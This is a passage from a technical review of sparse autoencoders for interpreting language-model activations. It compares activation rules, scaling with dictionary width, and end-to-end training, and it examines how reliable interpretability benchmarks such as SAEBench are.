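where A is the average rise in squared error from switching the latent off on tokens whose score is exactly θ, and p(θ) is the density of scores at that point. If A is less than λ, the latent isn't worth its cost on those tokens, and training raises the threshold. In the one-dimensional example A is θ², so the threshold settles at √λ, which is the ideal cut-off.

Few tokens have a score of exactly θ, so the method estimates the gradient from tokens whose scores fall within a small window around θ. Too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy, and too wide a window makes it biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a width of 0.001 worked well across models after they rescaled the activations to a standard size.

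The usual objection to JumpReLU is that λ sets L0 only indirectly, so reaching a particular sparsity may take several training runs. The training loss can instead penalise the squared relative gap between the actual L0 and a target. In 2026, He and colleagues used a target L0 for their Qwen3 autoencoders.

Compared with the Gated design, JumpReLU and TopK also produce more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of 131,000 latents. But 80 latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens would account for an average of eight active latents per token, so someone examining the active latents would see them far more often than that percentage suggests.

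### Comparing the rules

The TopK rule comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, but the main comparisons of these designs on language models date from 2024. Each team found its own design better than the others or level with the best. Gated autoencoders beat ReLU ones at every site in a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found TopK roughly level with Gated on squared error and better at preserving the model's predictions. TopK also beat ReLU, by a margin that grew with dictionary size. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK and consistently beat Gated.

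Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK outperformed both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, its squared error was lower than JumpReLU's at 16, 32 and 64 active latents, but its splice loss, the increase in the language model's loss when reconstructions replace the original activations, was lower only at 16. They trained on 1 billion tokens, compared with 8 billion in the JumpReLU study, and their Gemma dictionary was one eighth the size. Gated and TopK autoencoders both outperformed ReLU autoencoders trained with a plain L1 penalty, which is good evidence for dropping that penalty, although the JumpReLU and BatchTopK studies did not repeat the comparison. The ranking of the replacements is much less certain and can depend on whether one measures squared error or splice loss.

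Work from 2026 mostly refines these rules. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces the fixed budget of active latents with sparsemax, which subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, where that number is whatever makes the outputs sum to one. The number of active latents then depends on how far apart the scores are. For example, scores of 3 and 0.5 leave one latent active, while scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 leave three. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the Gated design to signed values, so one latent can represent two opposite properties.

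*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) replaces the encoder's nonlinearity with a learned ratio of polynomials, clamped at zero. Under assumptions about how errors in the latents carry through the decoder, it proves that this design can achieve lower error than JumpReLU at the same sparsity, and lower error than TopK if k is large enough. The proof keeps the same set of active latents and improves only their values. This fits Gao and colleagues' test, in which better values noticeably reduced the error even for TopK. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the better autoencoder.

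### Reading a sparsity-fidelity curve

Papers usually compare designs by plotting a measure of error against L0. Each point is a separately trained autoencoder, and varying λ or k traces out a curve. The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in error at equal sparsity, and the horizontal gap is the difference in the number of active latents at equal error. A design is a Pareto improvement over another if its error is lower at every L0.

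Dictionaries whose curves are compared should have the same size and training budget. Matching L0 exactly is difficult for designs that set it through λ. Gao and colleagues interpolated between trained autoencoders, whereas the JumpReLU study used the autoencoder with the closest L0 when comparing at a fixed sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues object that the latter approach sometimes compared autoencoders with quite different L0.

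The method used to reach a given L0 also affects reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and then discarding its smaller latents sometimes gave lower error than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity directly. A ReLU autoencoder's high error at a given L0 may therefore be due more to shrinkage during training than to a bad dictionary.

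Moving along a trade-off curve towards lower reconstruction error can make the dictionary worse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on synthetic activations with known features. It counted a feature as recovered if the cosine between its direction and the closest decoder direction was at least 0.9.

| Active latents | Reconstruction error | True features recovered |
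|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The autoencoder with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. With too many latents available, it could combine several wrong directions to reproduce each activation. An L1 autoencoder with about four active latents recovered 77% of the features, so TopK had an advantage at equal sparsity. Between 9 and 13 active latents, TopK's error was about a tenth of L1's, but both recovered few features. The recovery figures cover only 22 features that the synthetic model represented well, and nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Even so, the result is a good reason not to choose L0 by reconstruction error alone.

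### What a wider dictionary buys

Adding latents while holding L0 fixed normally lowers the error, because the autoencoder can choose from more specialised directions. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to TopK autoencoders on GPT-4, with n latents in the dictionary and k active:

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first term depends on n, so the fit implies an error floor that width cannot remove. The formula applies when k is small compared with the dimension of the activation. Putting in some values gives:

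| Active latents | 131,072 in dictionary | 1 million | 16.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

With k = 32 active latents, making the smallest dictionary 128 times as wide reduces the FVU from 0.42 to 0.30. Quadrupling k instead reduces it to 0.34, about as much as making the dictionary 19 times as wide. Width also helps more when k is larger. Doubling the width cuts the first term by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128.

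A similar pattern appears outside language-model activations. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of abstracts from astronomy and computer science papers. At k = 16, error scaled as n to the power −0.12 or −0.13, so each doubling of n reduced it by 8–9%. At the same k, the first term in Gao and colleagues' formula has an exponent of −0.13.

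Widening the dictionary takes much more compute. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary width. If the compute per token is proportional to n, a dictionary ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute. More capable models also need wider dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k.

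Part of the gain comes from giving the code more capacity. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes up to about 426 bits with 131,072 latents and 650 bits with 16.8 million. A wider dictionary should therefore reconstruct better even if its extra latents don't correspond to anything the model uses.

Adding latents doesn't always improve fidelity at a given L0. On attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that autoencoders with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than those with 16,000 at the same L0. At one early layer, the larger ones also explained unusually little of the variance. They suggest that broad features had split into narrower, less stable ones, and that absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one's role, had made this worse. They didn't test that explanation, and training difficulties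 could have the same effect.

### What a one-pass encoder misses

All these designs compute their scores with a single matrix multiplication. For a fixed dictionary, this generally doesn't find the best sparse code, because directions overlap. Suppose a dictionary contains a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), and the activation is 2a + c = (2, 0, 1). If the encoder scores each latent by its dot product with the activation, a scores 2, b scores 1.6 and c scores 1. TopK with k = 2 picks a and b instead of a and c, because b's overlap with a gives it a higher score than c.

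Matching pursuit avoids this mistake by choosing one latent at a time. It picks a, subtracts 2a from the activation, and scores the latents against the remainder, (0, 0, 1). b scores 0 and c scores 1, so it picks c and the reconstruction is exact.

A trained encoder can do better than dot products because its matrix need not match the decoder's. In this example, which has three latents in three dimensions, some encoder matrix would separate the latents perfectly. No encoder matrix can do this when the number of latents, M, exceeds the number of dimensions, n. If the activation is Dz, the encoder's scores before the offset are EDz, which equal z for every possible code only if ED is the identity matrix. That identity matrix has rank M, but ED has rank at most n. Thresholds can remove small amounts of interference but not all of it.

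Another family of methods starts with a rough code and improves it repeatedly. For codes with no negative values, the standard algorithm, ISTA, repeats the step

z ← ReLU(z + η Dᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ)

where η is a step size and λ the strength of an L1 penalty. Starting from z = 0, the first step gives ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ), which has exactly the form of a ReLU autoencoder's encoder. A sparse autoencoder in effect learns one good step and stops. FISTA is a faster version of the same algorithm. Each further step costs about as much as running the whole autoencoder once.

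In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how much encoding in a single step hurts performance. They generated synthetic activations from known sparse codes, left some combinations of concepts out of training, and tested on those. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly, and a classifier using them reached about 97% accuracy on the held-out combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. The autoencoders did much worse, and their codes gave no consistent advantage over a classifier on the raw activations. One of the autoencoders used matching pursuit as its encoder.

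Replacing each autoencoder's encoder with FISTA, while keeping its dictionary, barely improved recovery of the true codes. The larger problem was the dictionary, whose directions were often substantially wrong. Better inference can reduce reconstruction error, as Gao and colleagues' adjusted values did, but it can't recover a concept whose direction is missing.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned dictionaries by alternating between FISTA and updates to the directions. With 100 concepts, this method recovered the codes almost perfectly from 1,000 examples, while sparse autoencoders fell short even with more data. With thousands of concepts, the alternating method failed too. With 5,000 concepts, the cosine between its directions and the true ones averaged only about 0.25.

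In text classification on eight datasets using Gemma-2-2B activations, average accuracy was 95.8% with codes from the alternating method, 94.6% with codes from a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% with the raw activations. The alternating method beat TopK on every dataset, by between 0.3 and 2.2 percentage points. The two methods differ in both dictionary and inference method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's contribution. It also doesn't show that the latents are easier to understand, because it tests what a classifier can read from the codes.

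### Deeper encoders and decoders

Adding layers to the encoder can approximate repeated inference with less compute. One established design turns a fixed number of ISTA steps into network layers and trains their parameters. The latents become harder to compute, but the decoder can stay linear, so each active latent still adds a fixed direction to the reconstruction. However, Bricken and colleagues raised the concern that elaborate encoders may detect structure the model itself can't use.

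A deeper decoder changes what a latent is. Suppose the decoder outputs

x̂ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) × v

for some direction v. If z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, the output is zero. If both are 1, the output is v. Latent 1 therefore has no direction of its own, because its effect depends on latent 2. Someone could no longer compare latents by the angles between their directions, split the reconstruction into separate contributions, or expect the same change to the model from turning a latent up on different tokens.

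A nonlinear decoder's extra flexibility can lower the error. In the extreme case, a powerful enough decoder could map each value of a single latent to a different training activation. The autoencoder would then have an L0 of one and no error on those activations, but all the structure would be inside the decoder. Sparsity-fidelity curves for linear and nonlinear decoders are therefore not comparable, because with a nonlinear decoder L0 no longer measures how much a person must read to understand the reconstruction.

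### Training on the model's output

The designs so far all learn to reproduce the activation, although later layers may ignore much of what it contains. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, train the autoencoder on the model's predictions instead. With the reconstruction spliced in and the model's weights frozen, they minimise

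KL divergence from the original predictions + λ × L1 penalty

End-to-end training has no loss term for matching the reconstruction to the activation. On GPT-2 small, splicing in its reconstructions raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as splicing in those from ordinary training at the same L0. Braun and colleagues also compared three autoencoders that raised the loss by similar amounts, each starting with 46,080 latents. One was trained to match the model's later activations as well as its predictions.

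| Training target | L0 | Latents alive | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Giving the ordinary autoencoder a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably improve its curve, so the advantage doesn't come from extra compute. Braun and colleagues also found that the directions in the ordinary dictionary were more tightly clustered, which suggests that it used latents for fine distinctions with little effect on the predictions.

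If an autoencoder is trained only on predictions, the spliced model may reach the right answer in a different way from the original model. Suppose the original model stores a person's name in one direction, and an attention head in a later layer reads it and raises the probability of that name. The autoencoder could write to a different direction that a later MLP layer happens to turn into the same increase. The KL divergence would be low, but the latent would describe a mechanism that the original model didn't use.

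Braun and colleagues saw signs of this. After the splice, activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with ordinary training, even though the predictions were about as close. The features also varied between training runs with different random seeds. They therefore added the squared error at every later layer to the loss. With that term, these activations were about as close to the originals as with ordinary training, and most of the improvement in L0 remained.

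The added term makes it less likely that the model reaches its output by a different route, but does not rule it out. The term leaves the spliced layer itself unconstrained, and a small squared error can still hide a change that matters. Measuring how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction is spliced in is also a problematic way to judge an autoencoder trained to minimise something very close to that rise. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation ought to explain more of the model's performance, so optimising for this is reasonable. That justifies the training target, but a small rise in loss is then weaker evidence that the latents follow the model's own computation. Checks that training did not optimise, such as intervening on individual latents, become more important.

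*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) argues that a short fine-tune can give the same benefit with less compute. Its method uses squared error alone for the first 95% of 500 million training tokens, then adds the KL term for the last 25 million. If those last tokens take 2 to 3.5 times as long to process, the whole run takes 5–13% longer. Keeping squared error in the loss also ties the reconstruction to the original activation, which should limit how far the latents come to rely on different pathways through the network.

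*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adapts the language model to the autoencoder, by training small additions to the model's weights. This could reduce the loss added by splicing in the autoencoder's reconstructions without changing the latents. But a smaller increase in the altered model's loss would not mean that the latents explained the original model any better.

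## Measuring whether the features can be understood and used

Low reconstruction error and a small L0 don't guarantee that anyone can understand or use the latents, so researchers test both separately. They have a language model describe the latents, check whether a few latents pick out a known concept, and switch latents off to see what else changes. Many recent comparisons use the versions of these tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues collected in *SAEBench*.

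### Explaining a latent and scoring the explanation

A dictionary of 65,000 latents is too large to interpret by hand. In automated interpretability, researchers show a language model some texts on which a latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and ask it what the texts have in common. They then test how well a second model, the judge, can predict the latent's behaviour on other text from the explanation alone.

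That test has several versions. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is usually the correlation between the predicted and true values. In detection, the judge predicts which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the latent fired on those tokens. An explanation that gives only the general topic can do well at detection, but simulation and fuzzing also require it to identify the right tokens.

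*SAEBench* uses detection, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a sample of 1,000 latents per autoencoder. Each latent's test set has 14 passages: the two that activate it most strongly, two sampled in proportion to how strongly they activate it, and ten random ones. The score is the share of passages the judge classifies correctly. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would score 10 out of 14, or 71%. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average of 84% for a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents, which is less than halfway from 71% to a perfect score.

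An explanation can be too broad and still score well. If a latent fires only on the word "plaintiff" and the explanation is "legal text", the judge will accept all four active passages and reject most of the random ones, which are rarely about law. An incomplete explanation can also score well. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. A purely random test set would probably contain neither, so it couldn't show that an explanation left one of them out. Including active passages helps, but if the latent fires more strongly on Socrates, those passages will mostly be about him, and the explanation "Socrates" will still score well.

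Even a perfect score leaves the second of Bricken and colleagues' conditions for interpretability, a consistent effect on later layers, untested.

### Finding known concepts with a few latents

Sparse probing is a way to find latents that detect a given concept, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. *SAEBench* has 35 of these yes-or-no tasks, covering professions, product reviews, natural languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, the researchers run 4,000 labelled texts through the autoencoder and average each latent's value over the tokens of a text. They keep the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative texts, fit a logistic regression to them, and measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. When k is 1, high accuracy means a single latent comes close to matching the concept.

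A latent can score well on this test without representing the labelled concept. If most of the nurses in the data are women, a latent that fires on text about women will predict "nurse" fairly well. The regression learns its own cutoff, so, as Chanin notes, firing weakly on texts where the concept is absent doesn't lower a latent's score. The test also covers only concepts that someone has labelled, which involve only a small part of the dictionary.

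### Changing latents and watching the side effects

Sparse probing can find one good latent for a concept even if dozens of others carry the same information. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added two tests that set latents to zero. If a few latents hold everything about a concept, zeroing them should remove the concept and nothing else.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. The researchers train a separate probe for gender, zero the n latents that contribute most to that probe, and test the biased classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is

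SCR = (accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 65% to 77% and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 12/30, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, with a probe for each. Zeroing the latents that matter most to the dentist probe should lower that probe's accuracy without affecting the other four. The researchers repeat this for every class. The score is the average accuracy lost by the targeted probes minus the average lost by the others, so losses of 20 and 3 percentage points would give a score of 0.17.

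Both scores depend on n, the number of latents zeroed. If n is too small, a concept spread over many latents remains. If n is too large, the zeroing also removes information the classifier needs for its intended task.

RAVEL, a test that *SAEBench* adapts from earlier work, transfers latent values from one word to another. For example, it copies selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the transfer changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others. A high score doesn't show that the copied latents contain everything about the country, because changing a few of them may be enough to change the answer.

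### Testing for absorption

Feature absorption needs its own test because it can occur with little effect on a latent's probing accuracy. For example, a latent for words that begin with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, on which more specific latents fire instead. *SAEBench* tests for absorption using first letters because the right answer is known for every token.

The researchers first train a probe on the original activations, which gives a direction p for each letter. They then use sparse probing to find the main latents for that letter, starting with the best one and adding another only if it clearly improves the probe. The test looks at tokens that the original probe classifies correctly but where the main latents supply less of p than the activation contains. For these tokens,

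absorption = contribution of other latents along p / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

If the main latents contribute 2 and the others contribute 6, absorption is 0.75. All other tokens that the probe classifies correctly count as zero. The published score is one minus the average, so higher is better.

With the default settings, any active latent that points even slightly along p can count as absorbing, so accidental overlaps make absorption look worse than it is. Spelling is also a narrow test, because an autoencoder could handle first letters well and still have an "animal" latent that fails to fire on dogs.

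### Where better reconstruction doesn't bring better scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from about 20 to 1,000. They compared ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK with two other designs, p-annealing and Matryoshka. P-annealing gradually changes the L1 penalty during training into something closer to a count of active latents. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first latents must reconstruct the activation on their own before later ones add detail.

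On Gemma-2-2B with fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK had the highest loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. The rankings differed on the other tests. Matryoshka generally did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at L0 between 40 and 200. P-annealing consistently had less absorption than Gated, although its reconstruction was worse. ReLU had the worst fidelity, but with 65,000 latents and L0 above 200 it had the highest accuracy when probing with a single latent.

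Widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents produced a similar conflict. Loss recovered and automated interpretability both improved, but absorption worsened for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR fell for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wider dictionaries split general concepts into fragments, each easy to describe but holding only part of the concept.

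The best L0 also depended on the test. Automated interpretability scores were often better with fewer active latents, whereas results on RAVEL, TPP and absorption improved with more. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. The results may also depend on the language model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, which probably represents concepts such as professions less well.

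Whitening the activations gives a more direct example of better probing with worse reconstruction. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders with and without whitening on the same two models. They applied the encoder and the sparsity rule to the whitened activations, but measured squared error on the activations' original scale.

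| Average score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Loss recovered | 98.0% | 95.4% | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |

The same penalty can produce a different L0 after whitening, which might explain the improvement for ReLU but can't explain it for TopK, where L0 is fixed. In a two-dimensional simulation, Sarawatula and Klindt found that the sparsest solution aligned with the true features only after whitening, so correlations in the data may cause ordinary training to learn the wrong directions.

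They describe the drop in fidelity as modest, but loss recovered can make a large drop look small. The share of loss not recovered more than doubled for ReLU, from 2.0% to 4.6%, and more than tripled for TopK, from 1.0% to 3.2%. That may be acceptable for finding latents for known concepts, but it may be too much for splicing the reconstruction into the model.

### Random networks as a control

If the latents describe something a model has learned, an autoencoder trained on an untrained model should score much worse. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1B by training one set of TopK autoencoders on the finished model and another on the same network with its initial random weights.

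The autoencoders for the finished model scored much better than those for the random network on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability, where both sets scored far above the raw coordinates of the residual stream. TPP was higher for the random network, though Karvonen and colleagues caution that this comparison is misleading because the random network's probes were less accurate to begin with. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used fuzzing to reach the conclusion in the title of their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

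This is probably because even a random transformer's activations depend on the current token. A latent can fire on one word and have an accurate explanation even though the network has learned nothing about language. Automated interpretability measures how easy a latent is to describe, so a high score isn't evidence that the latent reflects something the model learned.

Another control keeps the trained language model and randomises the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chanin, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that such baselines matched trained autoencoders on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For sparse probing, this is more troubling than the random-network result, because a good probing score may show that the language model represents a concept without showing that training the autoencoder helped to isolate it.

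### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin audited six scores from the *SAEBench* suite in three ways. He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, with different random seeds, so any variation must come from the test itself. The table shows how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be statistically reliable at the 95% level.

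| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. Sparse probing scores vary much less when more datasets are used. The 113-dataset version, which *SAEBench* added after publication, also tunes its probes by cross-validation.

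Chanin next tracked SCR and TPP while autoencoders trained. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as training went on. With only 10 zeroed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders he tested. He takes this as evidence against the two scores because he assumes that training improves a dictionary. That may not always hold, since *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found that a dictionary with lower error can contain fewer of the true features.

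His third check avoids the assumption by using synthetic activations with 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders on them, each with 4,096 latents, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. To measure quality, he matched each decoder direction to a different true direction and averaged the cosines of the pairs. He then ranked the autoencoders by this average and by each benchmark score. A correlation of 1 between the quality ranking and a benchmark ranking would mean they were identical.

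| Latents zeroed | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.60 |

With 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although its result in the table looks acceptable. When Chanin varied the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. TPP does better when more latents are zeroed, but in that setting it correlated even more strongly with quality when he tested it on features that the dictionary had no room for, so it is evidently measuring something else. Chanin recommends against using either score.

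Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the dictionary could be expected to contain. But with 16 latents it saturated, as accuracy on single features exceeded 99% for almost every autoencoder even though their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because both require real language.

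Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka that differed only in the number of nested levels, with three training runs for each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from random variation: four measures of reconstruction, sparse probing on 113 datasets with one or five latents, and RAVEL. On several of the others, including SCR with 10 latents, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs.

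These findings weaken the case for Matryoshka, since SCR and TPP are two of the tests it led on. Its lead on RAVEL and sparse probing is more credible, and Chanin didn't audit the absorption test. Sarawatula and Klindt also reported large gains on SCR and TPP from whitening ReLU autoencoders, but those gains are best ignored. Their gain of about 5 points on sparse probing is larger than the noise in a single run and appeared in both designs.

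### Giving more weight to the latents that matter

An average over randomly chosen latents treats a latent that fires constantly the same as one that almost never does. Zhang and Wang argue that this overlooks the latents that dominate explanations. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

dominance = latent's value / sum of all latents' values

Zhang and Wang found that, across hundreds of autoencoders, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on each input, and for over 30% in some autoencoders. In GPT-2 small, autoencoders with lower L0 had more concentrated activation for 17 of 18 combinations of design and width. They also report that the dominant latents tend to be less interpretable and more redundant.

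Suppose 990 latents have an interpretability score of 0.9 and ten have a score of 0.5, but those ten account for 30% of the activation. The plain average is 0.896. The activation-weighted average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, which better describes what someone would see when reading the active latents on a token.

Zhang and Wang derive this concern from a general account of what a dictionary is for. A person can meaningfully attribute a model's behaviour to latents only if latents and concepts correspond one to one. The dictionary should therefore cover every concept, with no duplicate or unused latents and only one concept per latent, and only a few latents should be active at a time. Much of this is hard to check, because nobody has a list of the model's concepts or knows how finely to divide them. For example, whether "dog" and "poodle" should have separate latents depends on what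 the explanation is for. The account is useful mainly for showing that no single score can cover everything people want from a dictionary.

### Controlling false discoveries

Searching a large dictionary for latents related to some property will produce chance matches. If 32,000 latents had nothing to do with sentiment and someone tested each at the usual 5% level, about 1,600 would pass. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) limits this problem with knockoffs, which are artificial variables that have the same correlations as the real latents but add no information about the label once the real latents are known.

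Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M and fitted a single logistic regression to them and their knockoffs, using 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. Each latent's score W is the absolute size of its weight minus that of its knockoff. An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of strongly negative scores is a guide to how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects latents with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

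(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries to at most 10%. It selected 129 latents, so at most 11 latents had scores of −t or below.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry real information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, but failing the test doesn't show that a latent is either of those. A latent for French text would rightly fail a test of sentiment in English reviews and could still be a good feature. The 10% guarantee also requires knockoffs drawn from the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, which is a poor match for latents whose values are often exactly zero. Passing the test shows that a latent helps predict the label, not that the language model uses it.

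### Agreement between training runs

If a dictionary were an inventory of the model's concepts, training the autoencoder again from different random weights should produce the same features. To measure agreement, researchers pair the decoder directions of the two dictionaries, choosing pairs with high cosine similarity, and then average the cosines or count the pairs above some cutoff. The pairing has to be one to one, or several latents in one dictionary could be matched to the same latent in the other.

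Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only about 30% of features recurred across runs, according to Chanin. This makes it hard to regard any one dictionary as the set of features that a model uses. But the other 70% could still be meaningful. A model may represent far more concepts than a dictionary can hold, and two runs could find different ones. The runs could also divide the same material differently, with one splitting legal text by country and the other by type of document.

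High agreement between training runs doesn't prove that their features are meaningful. Two runs can share an artefact of the training method, and both are likely to find a direction that accounts for most of the variance, whether or not it corresponds to a concept. Agreement is most useful for checking a specific claim. If a conclusion depends on one latent, a researcher can train a second autoencoder and see whether a similar latent appears.

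### Steering and detection compared with simpler methods

Steering adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream, for example to make the model write about cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more interpretable autoencoders are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels, and scored each with *SAEBench*'s automated interpretability test. To score steering, they had a language model rate how well each response included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

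Wang and colleagues compared the autoencoders' rankings for interpretability and steering using Kendall's coefficient, which depends on how often the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steers better. The coefficient was 0.30, meaning the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relationship was strongest in autoencoders with about 50 active latents, where the coefficient was 0.54. At 520 and 820 active latents, the coefficients were slightly negative but not reliably different from zero.

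They then chose latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. The comparison was still between whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether the easily explained latents within one autoencoder steer better than the rest. But a weak relationship is understandable, because the interpretability score measures how well an explanation predicts when a latent fires, while steering depends on how the latent's decoder direction affects the output.

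Simpler methods often work better than either kind of latent. Peng and colleagues review two large comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 concepts on Gemma-2-9B and found that those using an autoencoder's latents did no better than those using the original activations, even with scarce data, unbalanced classes or mislabelled examples. Wu and colleagues tested detection of 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, and four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, beat the autoencoder. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat it in their steering tests. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

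The detection result is unsurprising because the encoder computes the latents from the activation. The latents therefore can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does, and they usually contain less. A classifier trained on labelled examples can use all of the activation's information directly. A sparse autoencoder would need some other advantage, such as letting a person see why the classifier gave its answer.

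### Discovering concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues reply that these comparisons all start with a known concept, whereas sparse autoencoders are most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, a researcher has to think of sycophancy before training a probe for it, but can search a dictionary's thousands of candidate features for those that predict an outcome.

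Movva and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and that human raters found them more helpful.

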